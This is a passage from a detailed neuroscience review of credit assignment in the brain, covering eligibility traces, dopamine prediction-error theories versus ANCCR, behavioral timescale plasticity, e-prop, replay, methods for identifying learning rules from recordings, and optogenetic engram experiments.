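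In the slices, the activity of the sending and receiving neurons always changed together. The theory has to work in a harder case, when an animal keeps seeing the same picture and feedback changes only the receiving neuron's activity. Researchers could test the part of the theory that assigns credit by repeating the experiment in slices of adult neocortex at natural calcium levels, keeping the input steady while the receiving neuron's activity rises or falls.

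## Learning when the outcome comes seconds or minutes later

In the slice experiments by Jang and colleagues, a full cycle of low and high activity lasted a fifth of a second. Outside the laboratory, the result of an action often comes much later, after the neurons responsible have stopped firing. *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards* gives the example of a cook who hears "great dinner!" and has to guess which part of the meal earned the praise. Researchers use the term temporal credit assignment for working out which earlier events led to a result.

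A synapse can take part in learning from a delayed outcome only if some physical trace of its activity remains when the outcome arrives. If the trace fades exponentially with time constant τ, the fraction left after time t is exp(−t/τ).

| Delay | τ = 20 milliseconds | τ = 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 milliseconds | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| 200 milliseconds | 0.00005 | 0.82 |
| 2 seconds | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.135 |
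| 1 minute | effectively 0 | 9 × 10⁻²⁷ |

The spike-timing rule relies on traces like those in the middle column. A trace with a time constant of one second could connect a lever press with food that arrives two seconds later, but not with food that arrives a minute later.

### Marking a synapse for later

The idea that synapses keep a slower trace is more than fifty years old. In a three-factor rule, activity in the sending and receiving neurons only marks the synapse. The mark is an eligibility trace, and the weight changes when a third signal, usually a chemical such as dopamine, arrives while some of the trace remains:

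rate of change of e = −e/τ + (presynaptic activity × postsynaptic activity)

rate of change of w = η × M × e

Here e is the eligibility trace, M is the level of the third signal relative to its baseline, and η sets the step size. Suppose the two neurons fire together and set the trace to 1, and a brief pulse of dopamine follows two seconds later. If τ is one second, the synapse changes by 13.5 per cent of the amount it would have changed had the dopamine arrived immediately. If dopamine instead falls below its baseline, the synapse weakens, and if dopamine stays at baseline, the synapse doesn't change.

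Madar and colleagues describe the physiological evidence for such traces as very recent. One of the clearest results came in 2014, when Sho Yagishita and colleagues activated single synapses in slices of mouse striatum and then released dopamine. The spines, the small bumps on a dendrite where most excitatory synapses sit, grew only if the dopamine arrived between about 0.3 and 2 seconds after the input.

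An eligibility trace depends on how recently a synapse was active, so it can credit synapses that had nothing to do with the outcome. Suppose a tone predicts food two seconds ahead, and a door slams 0.2 seconds before the food. When the food arrives, the trace for the slam is 0.82 and the trace for the tone is 0.135, so the slam gets six times as much credit. Many repetitions would correct this, because the door doesn't usually slam before food. A longer trace would treat the two sounds more equally, but it would also mark every other synapse active in the meantime. And if M is one value for all neurons, learning in large networks is as slow as it is with the broadcast rewards discussed earlier.

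### Dopamine and the error in predicted reward

The third signal also has to convey more than reward, or synapses would keep strengthening long after the animal had learned what to expect. In the 1960s Leon Kamin found that once a rat has learned that one cue predicts an outcome, it learns almost nothing about a second cue presented alongside the first. Kamin called this blocking, and it suggests that animals learn from outcomes they failed to predict.

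In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto turned this idea into temporal difference learning, an algorithm that updates predictions from moment to moment. The algorithm assigns each situation a value, V, which is the total reward expected from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The reward prediction error is

δ = r + γ × V(next) − V(now)

where r is any reward that arrives during the step and γ, a number slightly below 1, discounts the future. After each step, V(now) rises by a fraction of δ.

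Suppose a cue leads to a short wait and then a reward of 1. The cue always comes as a surprise, so the situation before it keeps a value of 0. If γ is 1 for simplicity and each value moves half of the way towards its target, the errors develop like this:

| | When the cue appears | When the wait begins | When the reward arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Trial 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
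| Trial 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The error moves from the reward to the cue. If the reward then fails to appear, the error at that moment is −1.

*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* explains that comparing neighbouring moments lets the algorithm connect events that are far apart in time. No trace has to last for the whole delay. But in the simplest version, the prediction moves back only one step per trial. If the brain divided a three-second delay into steps of a tenth of a second, the cue would have no value until about the thirtieth trial. Eligibility traces that cover several steps speed this up.

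In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that many dopamine neurons in the midbrains of macaques behaved like δ. They fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, fired less when an expected reward did not come, and kept their usual rate when a reward came as predicted. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, report that 55 to 80 per cent of recorded neurons behaved this way, and consider the basic finding one of the most replicated in neuroscience. Steinberg and colleagues found causal evidence by repeating Kamin's blocking experiment and using light to make rats' dopamine neurons fire when the fully predicted reward arrived. The rats then did learn about the second cue, as they should if dopamine acts as a prediction error.

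### The dispute over what dopamine signals

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argued that earlier experiments had supported the prediction error theory only because they tested it in situations where a rival theory predicted the same results. They ran eleven tests for which the two theories predicted different results, measuring dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where the case for prediction errors seemed strongest.

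In the simplest test, experimenters gave drops of sugar water at random times, on average every 12 seconds, to mice that had never taken part in an experiment. A prediction error should be largest for the first drops and shrink slightly as the mouse comes to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse. In another test, one cue led to a second cue, which led to the reward, and the experimenters suppressed the dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. Temporal difference learning predicted that the mice would not learn, but all of them did.

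The rival theory, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), has the animal look back from each reward and ask what came before it. The animal then converts the answer into a prediction with Bayes' rule:

P(reward given cue) = P(cue given reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

If a tone came before 9 of the last 10 rewards, and 20 tones played in the same period, the chance that a tone leads to a reward is 0.9 × 10/20, or 0.45. Rewards are rarer than sights and sounds, so looking back from each reward takes less work than predicting what will follow every cue. On this theory, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its cause.

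Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard replied with *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025). Mice learned that a cue predicted a reward, and then received extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, licking and dopamine responses to the original cue both fell. When another cue announced the extra rewards, neither changed. A theory that looks back from rewards has trouble explaining this difference, because the original cue comes before a smaller share of rewards in both cases. Temporal difference learning can explain it if the time between trials has a value. Unannounced rewards raise that value, perhaps from 0 to 0.3, so a cue worth 1 produces a prediction error of only 0.7. Announced rewards mostly raise the value of their own cue instead.

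Jeong and colleagues had anticipated this kind of reply. They conceded that they could not rule out every way of dividing an animal's experience into situations, and objected that being free to choose any of them makes temporal difference learning unfalsifiable at present. That is a fair criticism of the theory in general, but the Harvard experiment is still evidence against ANCCR.

The laboratory behind ANCCR has since reported a finding that ordinary temporal difference models struggle to explain. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained mice with a tone that always came 1.25 seconds before sugar water. With a minute between trials, the mice took 94 trials on average to start licking after the tone. With ten minutes between trials, they took 8.8. Both groups needed about an hour and a half of training,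 even though one had about a tenth as many trials. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after fewer trials with the longer gap, 3.6 instead of 36. The pattern did not hold with an hour between trials, when the mice took 3.6 trials to learn instead of the 1.3 predicted from the spacing.

Burke and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice that had only six trials a day, a minute apart, learned as slowly per trial as those that had fifty. Keeping the six-trial mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes didn't speed up their learning. ANCCR predicts the scaling because the animal updates its backward-looking estimate only at rewards, so rarer rewards must count for more to keep the estimate covering the same stretch of the past.

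ANCCR's advantage over temporal difference learning depends on which version of temporal difference learning it is compared with. On a measure where lower scores mean a better fit, ANCCR scored 347 and the standard model scored 446. But when Burke and colleagues gave the temporal difference model the same learning-rate scaling, it scored 353. The result therefore shows that the standard model is missing something, but it is less decisive evidence about what dopamine signals.

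Other evidence makes any single answer look doubtful. Dudhabhate and Costa describe dopamine neurons that respond when the flavour of a reward changes but its value does not, and experiments in which dopamine supports learning without any reward. They expect the temporal difference account to be greatly improved or given up. At the level of a synapse, though, the two theories have much in common. In both, dopamine signals that something worth learning from has happened. Neither explains how changes in the synapses of a particular neuron, several steps from the muscles, could depend on whether that neuron's activity helped.

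### Plateau potentials and changes that reach across seconds

BTSP instead bridges a gap of seconds with a signal that arises inside the receiving neuron. Jeffrey Magee's laboratory discovered it while recording from single CA1 neurons in mice running on a treadmill. Occasionally a silent neuron produced a plateau potential and then fired at about the same spot on the following laps, which made it a place cell. The experimenters could also turn a silent neuron into a place cell by injecting current into it at one place on the treadmill for a few laps.

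The new place field began well before the spot where the plateau had occurred, as if inputs active seconds earlier had become stronger. The laboratory confirmed in brain slices that a plateau strengthens synapses that were active more than a second before it. Thomas O'Dell later stimulated one group of fibres weakly, then used a second group to make the cells fire bursts up to four seconds later. The first group's synapses became stronger.

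Modellers describe BTSP with two fading signals, one at each recently active synapse and one that the plateau spreads through the dendrites. A synapse changes according to how much the two overlap. With illustrative time constants of 1.5 seconds for the synaptic signal and 0.5 seconds for the plateau signal, an input two seconds before the plateau produces about 14 times as much change as an input two seconds after it. The full window extends about five seconds before and after the plateau.

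The window lasts a fixed time, so the distance it covers depends on how fast the mouse runs. If the mouse is running at 10 centimetres a second, an input active two seconds before the plateau comes from a point 20 centimetres back. At 30 centimetres a second, it comes from 60 centimetres back. As this predicts, faster mice form wider place fields.

The synaptic signal in BTSP looks like an eligibility trace, but it differs from the one in most three-factor rules. Milstein, Li and colleagues point out in *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* that BTSP strengthened many inputs when the receiving cell neither fired nor showed any measurable rise in voltage at its cell body. The trace apparently needs only presynaptic activity, which would make BTSP a clear departure from Hebb's proposal.

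The changes are also large. Madar and colleagues estimate from models that the maximum strengthening is 8 to 16 times that of the spike-timing rule, so one plateau can be enough to create a place field.

### Why old place fields move

A rule this strong would soon push every synapse to its maximum if it could only strengthen them. Milstein and colleagues tested 24 neurons that already had a place field. They evoked plateaus 26 times, up to 150 centimetres from the existing field on a circular track about 185 centimetres long. A new field formed near the plateau and the old one faded.

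One possible explanation was that synapses weaken when the cell is already active. Milstein and colleagues tested this by artificially changing the cell's voltage, and it made no difference to the direction of the change. Their models pointed instead to the existing strength of each synapse, with weak inputs growing stronger and strong ones growing weaker. A simple rule with this property is

Δw = a × (1 − w) − b × w

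where w runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that a is 0.6 for inputs active near the plateau and 0.05 for inputs active a few seconds away, while b is 0.2 for both. After three plateaus, a weak input near the new location rises from 0.1 to 0.74, and a strong input from the old field falls from 0.9 to 0.50. The place field has moved. If the plateau occurs inside the existing field, where the inputs are already strong, little changes, which also matches the recordings.

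Other rules also fit the data. In *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields*, Cone and Shouval (2021) give each synapse separate traces for strengthening and weakening, both lasting seconds. In another model, plateaus only strengthen synapses, and the cell quickly weakens other synapses to compensate. Experimenters have not yet distinguished between these rules.

The evidence that BTSP operates in ordinary learning is good but mostly indirect. In *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations*, Grienberger and Magee (2022) found that silent neurons acquired place fields in a single lap, after an average of 22.6 laps. These neurons had hardly ever fired at the field's location before that lap, whereas the spike-timing rule would need repeated firing there to build up a field gradually.

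The modelling study from Sheffield's laboratory, described earlier, adds evidence from later laps. Under BTSP a field can shift forwards or backwards, because each plateau pulls it towards where the plateau occurs. From the movements of more than 2,000 fields, the group estimated that a plateau strong enough to change synapses accompanies at most one in 200 spikes in a new environment and one in 500 in a familiar one. The chance is highest just after a field appears, then falls, but not to zero. The study inferred these plateaus from the shifts rather than recording them. Timothy O'Leary of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved, told The Transmitter that he thought Hebbian plasticity probably plays some part in learning.

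### What triggers a plateau, and whether it carries an error

The timing of a plateau determines what the cell learns, but nobody can yet predict when one will occur. Joint input from CA3 and the entorhinal cortex does not always trigger one, because local inhibition can prevent it. The frequency of plateaus is also uncertain. One group recorded 1.8 plateau-associated bursts per 100 spikes in familiar surroundings, while others have reported far fewer or far more.

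If plateaus occurred at random, BTSP would store what happened around them without improving anything. One theory holds that they signal errors. The entorhinal cortex supplies a target signal, inhibitory cells track CA1's current activity, and a plateau occurs when the target signal exceeds the inhibitory one. Madar and colleagues cite a network built on this principle that classified images about as well as one trained with backpropagation. *Learning Dependent Feedback Regulations of Behavioral Timescale Synaptic Plasticity* (Martin, 2026) tested the inhibitory half of the theory in the hippocampus. One class of inhibitory cell came to match CA1 activity as learning progressed, and manipulating these cells changed how often plateaus and place fields appeared. The theory predicts this matching. The effect of the manipulation is weaker evidence, because less inhibition should make plateaus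 more common whether or not they signal an error. It is also unclear how the entorhinal cortex would select the few CA1 neurons that should change.

Researchers haven't agreed on the physical basis of the long trace either. Calcium in a spine returns to normal within tens of milliseconds, far too soon to serve as the trace. Cells may store some of it in an internal compartment, the endoplasmic reticulum, and release it when the plateau arrives. *A critical role for CaMKII in behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported a severe loss of BTSP in mice with a mutation that shortens the activity of the enzyme CaMKII. But CaMKII is also essential for ordinary LTP, and in BTSP experiments it became active along a stretch of dendrite, not just at the stimulated synapses. It may therefore help a synapse change without being the trace that marks which synapses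 should change.

Researchers do not yet know how far BTSP extends beyond the hippocampus, which matters for theories of the cortex. Neocortical pyramidal neurons produce plateaus, and slices of prefrontal cortex show a change that spans a long delay, but this change depends on timing very differently than BTSP in CA1 does. No experiment has yet shown that an animal needs BTSP to learn a delayed association, because experimenters lack a way to block plateaus directly. BTSP also assigns credit imprecisely, since it changes every suitable input within a window of several seconds, and it saturates too quickly to average over many experiences.

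### Running the history backwards

Engineers solve the problem of delay with backpropagation through time, which looks even less biological than ordinary backpropagation. It is used in recurrent networks, where neurons feed back onto one another, so activity at one moment influences activity later. The method treats each moment as a separate layer and stores the activity of every neuron at every step. Once the outcome is known, it works backwards from the last step to the first, calculating how much each earlier activity contributed to the error. A network of 1,000 neurons that runs for ten seconds in one-millisecond steps has to store ten million values. To learn this way, a brain would need an equally complete record and a way to play it backwards while assigning errors.

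In a simple case, the network can compute the gradient without storing its history or running a backward pass. Suppose one neuron keeps half of its activity from each step to the next and adds its input multiplied by a weight. The inputs at three successive steps are 1, 0 and 2, and the error appears at the end. A backward pass would count the last input in full, the middle one by a half and the first by a quarter, so the gradient is the error multiplied by 2 + 0 + 0.25, or 2.25. The synapse can reach the same number by keeping a running total, which it halves at each step before adding the new input. The total goes from 1 to 0.5 to 2.25. This running total is an eligibility trace, and multiplying it by the error gives exactly the same gradient.

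With many neurons, the trace takes much more memory and computation. A change in one synapse affects its own neuron, then the neurons that neuron contacts, and then perhaps the first neuron again. To keep exact totals, each synapse would need a separate trace for its effect on every neuron in the network. A fully connected network of 1,000 neurons would need a billion traces, most of them for a synapse's effect on neurons it does not touch.

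E-prop, which Guillaume Bellec, Wolfgang Maass and colleagues published in 2020, keeps only the part of the gradient that a synapse could calculate locally. Each synapse has one trace of its effect on the receiving neuron. Each neuron gets its own learning signal from the current output errors, which can arrive through random weights, as in feedback alignment. The synapse's weight changes in proportion to the trace multiplied by the learning signal. This makes e-prop a three-factor rule whose third factor, the learning signal, differs from neuron to neuron.

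E-prop's approximation leaves out delayed effects that pass through other neurons. Suppose neuron A fires briefly and starts activity in neuron B that lasts until the outcome. If A has no slowly changing internal state, the traces at its synapses will have faded by then, and e-prop will give those synapses no credit. Backpropagation through time would credit them through A's effect on B. E-prop reduces this problem by using neurons with slow internal variables, such as a firing threshold that rises after each spike and takes seconds to recover. The more slowly those variables change, the longer the delay e-prop can bridge.

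### Minutes, hours and days

Making traces last longer is impractical for delays of minutes, because nearly every synapse in use would be marked by the time the outcome arrived. Burke and colleagues used ten-minute intervals, but these were between one reward and the next. The tone and its reward were always close together, so learning did not have to bridge the ten minutes. For longer gaps, the leading idea is that the brain reactivates the earlier event so that a learning rule with a short time window can act on it.

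Replay in the hippocampus is one candidate for bridging the delay. When a rat rests or sleeps after running along a track, its place cells often fire again in the same order, roughly twenty times faster, so two seconds of running are replayed in 100 milliseconds. Over that interval, a trace with a time constant of 20 milliseconds would still fall to 0.7 per cent of its initial value, but a trace with a time constant of one second would fall only to 90 per cent. Place cells also fire in reverse order, often just after the animal reaches a reward. This resembles the backward pass of backpropagation through time, but there is no evidence that it carries the errors that pass would calculate.

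In 2009, Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues interrupted ripples, the brief bursts of hippocampal activity in which most replay occurs, while rats rested after training. The rats learned a maze more slowly, which showed that replay, or something else that happens during ripples, matters for learning. Because the interruptions disrupted both, the experiment doesn't show that replay assigns credit.

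Something also has to select the right event to reactivate, and part of that mechanism is becoming clear for taste aversion. After a single bad experience, a rat will avoid a flavour it tasted hours before falling ill, especially if the flavour was new. In 2025 Christopher Zimmerman and colleagues reported that in mice, signals of illness reactivated the amygdala neurons that had responded to a recent new flavour. Neurons that reactivated more strongly also showed a larger increase in their response when the mouse tasted the flavour again. The brain links illness more readily to new flavours than to familiar ones or to sights and sounds, which leaves fewer events to select from.

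A student who gets a disappointing exam result two weeks later has no such shortcut. She can remember how she revised, reason about what went wrong and imagine doing it differently. This brings the recalled events and the result to mind together, so mechanisms that work over seconds could link them. But it requires a memory that has lasted two weeks and enough understanding to identify the likely cause, and no learning rule described so far explains how neurons would provide either.

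## Whether the brain's learning rules can be recovered from data

Theorists have proposed many learning rules, and most of them improve performance in at least some simulation. Neuroscientists could narrow the choice by recording from an animal as it learns and inferring which rule changed its synapses. This is difficult because two rules can produce the same behaviour even when the changes they make differ at every synapse.

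### Objective, rule and architecture

In 2019 Blake Richards and colleagues argued that neuroscientists should describe a learning brain by its objective, its learning rules and its architecture. The objective is the quantity that improves, such as the accuracy of a throw, and the architecture is how the neurons connect and respond to their inputs. Claims about the brain often mix these up. "The brain minimises prediction error", for example, specifies only an objective. A network could minimise that error by backpropagation, by node perturbation or through several of the cortical circuits described earlier. Architecture can also handle part of what a learning rule would otherwise have to do, as in the electric fish, where fixed wiring gives each output cell predictions of the right sign.

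Suppose two neurons control a cursor. The activity of the horizontal neuron sets how far right the cursor is, and the activity of the vertical neuron sets how far up. Both start at 0, and the target is 4 to the right and 0 up. The objective and the architecture stay the same, so only the learning rule can vary. Under an accurate rule, each neuron's activity changes after every attempt by half of its own error (target minus actual position). Under a skewed rule, the teaching signal mixes the two errors:

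change in horizontal neuron = ½ × (horizontal error − vertical error)

change in vertical neuron = ½ × (horizontal error + vertical error)

| Corrections made | Accurate rule (right, up) | Skewed rule (right, up) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |
| 2 | 3, 0 | 4, 2 |
| 3 | 3.5, 0 | 5, 1 |
| 4 | 3.75, 0 | 5, 0 |
| 20 | 4.00, 0.00 | 4.00, 0.00 |

The skewed rule turns every correction by 45 degrees, but any other angle below 90 would also bring the cursor to the target if the steps were small enough. Infinitely many rules therefore fit the final behaviour. An experimenter who recorded the neurons only after practice could not tell which rule had operated, though recording the first correction would have been enough. A copy of the trained brain could match everything the original does now and still learn its next skill differently.

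The final weights can sometimes show which learning rule a network used. If the three-neuron chain starts with weights of 0.5 and 2 and learns in small steps, backpropagation ends with weights of 0.93 and 2.15, while feedback alignment, with a backward weight of 1, ends with 0.88 and 2.26. Both pairs of weights give an output of 2. To tell the rules apart from these weights, an experimenter would have to know the starting weights and measure the final ones to within a few per cent.

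### Two rules in one neuron

The search becomes harder if neurons follow more than one rule. In April 2025 William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama published evidence in *Science* that individual neurons follow at least two. *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes the experiment. Over two weeks, mice learned to press a lever for water when they heard a tone. The researchers imaged layer 2/3 pyramidal neurons in the motor cortex with two sensors, one for glutamate arriving at a synapse and one for calcium in the receiving neuron, so they could compare each synapse's input with its neighbours' input and with the neuron's output.

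On basal dendrites, synapses strengthened if they were active when the neuron fired, as Hebb proposed. On apical dendrites, they strengthened if nearby synapses were active at the same time, which produced clusters of strengthened synapses. In simplified form:

basal change ∝ input to the synapse × output of the neuron

apical change ∝ input to the synapse × input to nearby synapses

Inputs that arrive together tend to make a neuron fire, so the two rules would often predict the same changes in ordinary recordings. The researchers separated the two rules' effects by suppressing some neurons' firing. Basal synapses on those neurons no longer strengthened with training, while apical synapses still strengthened in clusters. Most of the strengthening happened in the first days of training, and it tended to happen in neurons that later became more involved in controlling the movement.

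The suppression test makes this more than a correlation, but it covers only one type of neuron in one area of the mouse brain. Wright and Komiyama (2025) say in *Your brain doesn’t learn the way we thought* that they don't know exactly why or how the rules differ. The basal result doesn't single out Hebb's rule, because a contrastive rule would also strengthen synapses whose input coincided with rising output. Neither rule, as described, includes a signal about whether the mouse got its water. Nobody yet knows how success or failure influences the conditions under which these synapses change, so Komiyama's claim in UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* that the discovery "fundamentally changes" how scientists understand credit assignment seems too strong.

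Other studies have found that learning affects parts of a neuron unequally, though not in the same pattern. Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022), in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, found that after mice learned to fear a sound, responses to it grew in the tuft dendrites of layer 2/3 neurons in the auditory cortex, but not in the basal dendrites. In the amygdala, *Compartmentalized dendritic plasticity during associative learning* (2022) found that fear learning changed dendrites and cell bodies differently, and that separate inhibition regulated the changes in each. Both studies measured calcium responses, which show where a neuron's responses changed but not which learning rule produced the change.

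The brain could use several learning rules to serve a single objective. In the branching dendrites that Safaai and colleagues analysed, a single objective required different changes on different branches. The two rules in the motor cortex could likewise serve one objective, or they could serve unrelated ones.

### Identifying a rule from its path

BTSP is probably the clearest case of a rule recovered from a living brain. Madar and colleagues explain that the Magee laboratory used models of its recordings from running mice to rule out the spike-timing rule before it experimented on brain slices. The rule was easier to recover because a brief event in one cell caused a large change by the next lap. Even so, several versions of BTSP fit the recordings, and most learning involves smaller changes in many cells over many days.

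In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020), Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues tested whether an experimenter could recognise a rule in this harder case. They trained 1,056 artificial networks on image and sound recognition, using various architectures and four learning methods. Two methods were versions of backpropagation that set the size of each step differently, and the others were feedback alignment and information alignment, a related method that also adjusts the backward weights during learning. Throughout training, the researchers recorded summary statistics of each layer, such as the median of its weights or the overall size of its activity. They then trained a classifier to identify from these statistics which method had trained each network.

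The best classifier rarely confused any two methods, and it did almost as well on architectures it had not been trained on. Information alignment and one version of backpropagation reached similar accuracy on a large set of photographs, yet the classifier separated them easily. So the way a network changes during training can reveal its learning rule even when its final performance does not.

Measurements spread widely across training were more useful for identifying the learning rule than the same number taken close together. In a comparison of feedback alignment with information alignment, recordings of activity tolerated noise and missing units best. Small errors in measuring the weights did more damage. Nayebi and colleagues suggest that activity from several hundred neurons, which experimenters can already record, might be enough. Data from adult animals at rest may not contain the necessary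 information. In 2020 Daniel Kunin and colleagues found that averaged responses from the visual cortex of adult macaques that were only looking at pictures could not distinguish between many kinds of learning rule.

Such a classifier would be very hard to use on a brain. It was trained on networks whose learning rules the researchers already knew, and nobody has a set of brains with known rules. It can also only output one of its four methods, so it would mislabel a brain that used burst coding. Nayebi and colleagues left out pure Hebbian learning, which fails to train such networks, and perturbation, which trains them too slowly. The classifier also did poorly when it was trained on networks that had learned with labels and tested on networks that had learned without them. This is a particular problem for neuroscience because the brain's objective is also unknown.

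Comparing trained networks with the brain is easier, but it can mislead. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) initially reported that predictive coding and STDP kept a network more similar to the early visual cortex than backpropagation did. The difference came from a software bug that affected only the predictive coding and STDP networks. After the bug was fixed, similarity fell more with predictive coding (by 0.040 on a correlation scale) than with backpropagation (by 0.031). A later correction adds that even the general loss of similarity with training depends on analysis choices.

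### Looking for a consistent bias

*Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (Portes, Schmid and Murray, 2022) proposes a test that needs no examples with known rules. The experimenter must instead know how each neuron affects behaviour, as Francioni and colleagues did when they assigned neurons to control a picture. Portes and colleagues simulated the test with a network standing in for a monkey's motor cortex. The network learned to move a cursor to one of four targets, then had to relearn the task after they changed the decoder, the set of weights that converts neural activity into cursor movement.

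The network had no immediate source of information about the new decoder. A supervised rule, which sends each neuron an estimate of its share of the error, therefore has to rely on an inaccurate estimate of the decoder, so its changes have a consistent bias, as under the skewed rule above. Node perturbation needs no estimate. Its changes scatter widely, but if the noise is equally strong in all directions, they average out to the gradient. In outline, the predicted changes are

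supervised rule: estimated decoder × error × activity

node perturbation: actual decoder × error × activity

summed over the trials in which most of the learning happens. To test these predictions, the experimenter works out how activity at one moment leads to activity at the next, early in learning and again late, and takes the difference. The prediction that correlates better with this difference points to the rule. In the two-neuron example, the skewed rule's first correction would have a correlation of 1 with its own prediction but only 0.71, the cosine of 45 degrees, with the prediction for node perturbation.

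In the simulations, the test worked whenever the estimated and actual decoders differed enough. It also worked when Portes and colleagues inferred the estimate from the network's activity under the old decoder, unless the old and new decoders were very similar. But if the network gradually improved its estimate, the difference between the rules faded. With strong visual feedback from the cursor, the test misidentified node perturbation. When the noise was confined to a few patterns of activity, the test could not reliably identify the supervised rule.

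The test detects bias, so it identifies the rule only if supervised learning is biased and node perturbation isn't. A brain that used supervised learning with an excellent estimate of the decoder would look as if it used node perturbation. The analysis also assumes that synapses change only within the recorded network, but Portes and colleagues expect the cerebellum and the basal ganglia (a group of deep structures that includes the striatum) to take part in this kind of learning.

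### Searching through many rules

A computer can also search a large family of rules for one that matches the data. In 2024 Yash Mehta and colleagues wrote the change in a synapse's strength as a flexible formula based on quantities such as presynaptic activity, reward and the synapse's current strength. They adjusted the formula until a model using it matched the observed learning over time. The method recovered known rules from simulated data, and when they applied it to the choices of fruit flies, the results suggested that the flies actively forget rewards.

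A search like this can find the right rule only if the data separate the terms in the formula. Suppose the candidate rule is

Δw = a × input × output + b × input × reward

and the neuron happens to fire on exactly the trials that end in reward. Output and reward then always have the same value, so the data determine only the sum of a and b. A rule with a at 0.3 and b at 0.1 fits exactly as well as one with a at 0.1 and b at 0.3, and so does every other pair that adds up to 0.4. A few trials in which the neuron fires without a reward would separate them. This is why interventions such as suppressing a neuron's firing can reveal more than longer recordings of normal behaviour.

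Basile Confavreux, Tim Vogels and colleagues reported in 2025 that an automated search had found thousands of very different sets of rules that gave simulated spiking networks stable activity and simple forms of memory. Those requirements therefore do little to narrow the choice. Detailed recordings of synapses changing in a living animal would probably exclude most of these sets of rules.

### Whether following the gradient is an explanation

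Even a successful search would leave a dispute about what the rule explains. In 2023 Blake Richards and Konrad Kording argued that research on plasticity had always been about gradients, whether or not physiologists used the word. For any small change in the weights,

fall in loss ≈ size of gradient × size of change × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the change and the direction in which the loss falls fastest. The loss falls only if θ is below 90 degrees, so any rule that improves performance through small changes must follow the gradient to some degree. On this view, the useful question is how closely it does so. At 45 degrees, a small change achieves 71 per cent of the improvement that an equally large change along the gradient would bring. At 60 degrees it achieves half, and at 89 degrees less than 2 per cent.

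The objection is that this condition excludes very little. Half of all random changes satisfy it, although in a network with a million weights the cosine for a random change is typically only about 0.001. In 2024, Lucas Shoji, Kenta Suzuki and Leo Kozachkov proved that a wide class of effective rules can be rewritten as gradient descent, given a suitable way to measure distances between sets of weights. If nearly every successful rule counts as gradient descent, a physiologist cannot use the label to decide which cell to record from or which molecule to block.

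A defender can reply that the degree of alignment with the gradient constrains biology, because it limits how fast an animal can learn. Node perturbation, for example, follows the gradient on average, but so noisily that large networks learn very slowly. If an animal learns a complex skill faster than a rule allows, that rule cannot be the whole explanation.

However, the angle depends on how one measures the size of a change. Suppose two synapses have strengths of 1 and 4, and strengthening either by the same small amount would lower the loss equally. If size means the absolute amount added, the most efficient change strengthens both equally. If it means the proportional increase, the most efficient change adds 16 times as much to the stronger synapse. These directions are 41 degrees apart, and physiologists do not know which measure suits real synapses. The argument also covers only small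 changes. A single plateau can change a synapse greatly under BTSP, and a large change can improve performance even when a small step in the same direction would make it worse.

Richards and Kording's argument is right for small changes, and it explains why a theory of learning has to include some way for information about the outcome to reach the synapses. But it does little to help us choose between theories, because feedback alignment, node perturbation and the dendritic models can all meet this condition. With a brain-machine interface, the experimenter sets both the objective and the decoder, and so can calculate how the controlling neurons' activity should change and compare that with how it does change. Nobody can yet write down the gradient that changes in a child's brain are supposed to follow as she learns to read.

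## Where learned information is stored and how it lasts

A child who learns to read can usually still read seventy years later, so the change in her brain outlasts the activity that caused it. Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an engram. On the standard view, which *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* traces to Hebb, the engram is a pattern of synaptic strengths in a network of neurons. Most versions also include which neurons connect to which. Long-term memories do not seem to need uninterrupted electrical activity. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) cites operations in which surgeons cool patients until their brains are electrically silent, and the patients still remember earlier events afterwards.

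### Switching memories on and off

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that label the neurons active during learning and later control them. In *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012) studied the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where being in any one place activates only 2 to 4 per cent of the main cells. They altered mice so that active cells there would make channelrhodopsin, a protein that lets blue light trigger spikes, unless the mice were taking a particular drug. They withdrew the drug for two days, gave the mice electric shocks in one chamber, restored the drug, and then shone light into the dentate gyrus in a different chamber.

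With the light on, the mice froze in fear about 15 per cent of the time, well above the level with the light off. The light had no such effect on mice that had received no shocks. It also had no such effect when the labelled cells had been active in a harmless place and the shocks came somewhere else, so activating just any group of dentate cells was not enough. Stimulating both sides of the brain raised freezing to about 35 per cent, compared with the roughly 60 per cent typical of mice returning to the place where they were shocked.

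Experimenters have also silenced or destroyed cells that took part in learning. According to the review *Engram neurons*, doing this in the hippocampus, the amygdala and several areas of cortex disrupted the particular memory but left the animals able to learn new things. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) describes how reactivating one memory's cells during a new experience can link that memory to the experience and create a false memory.

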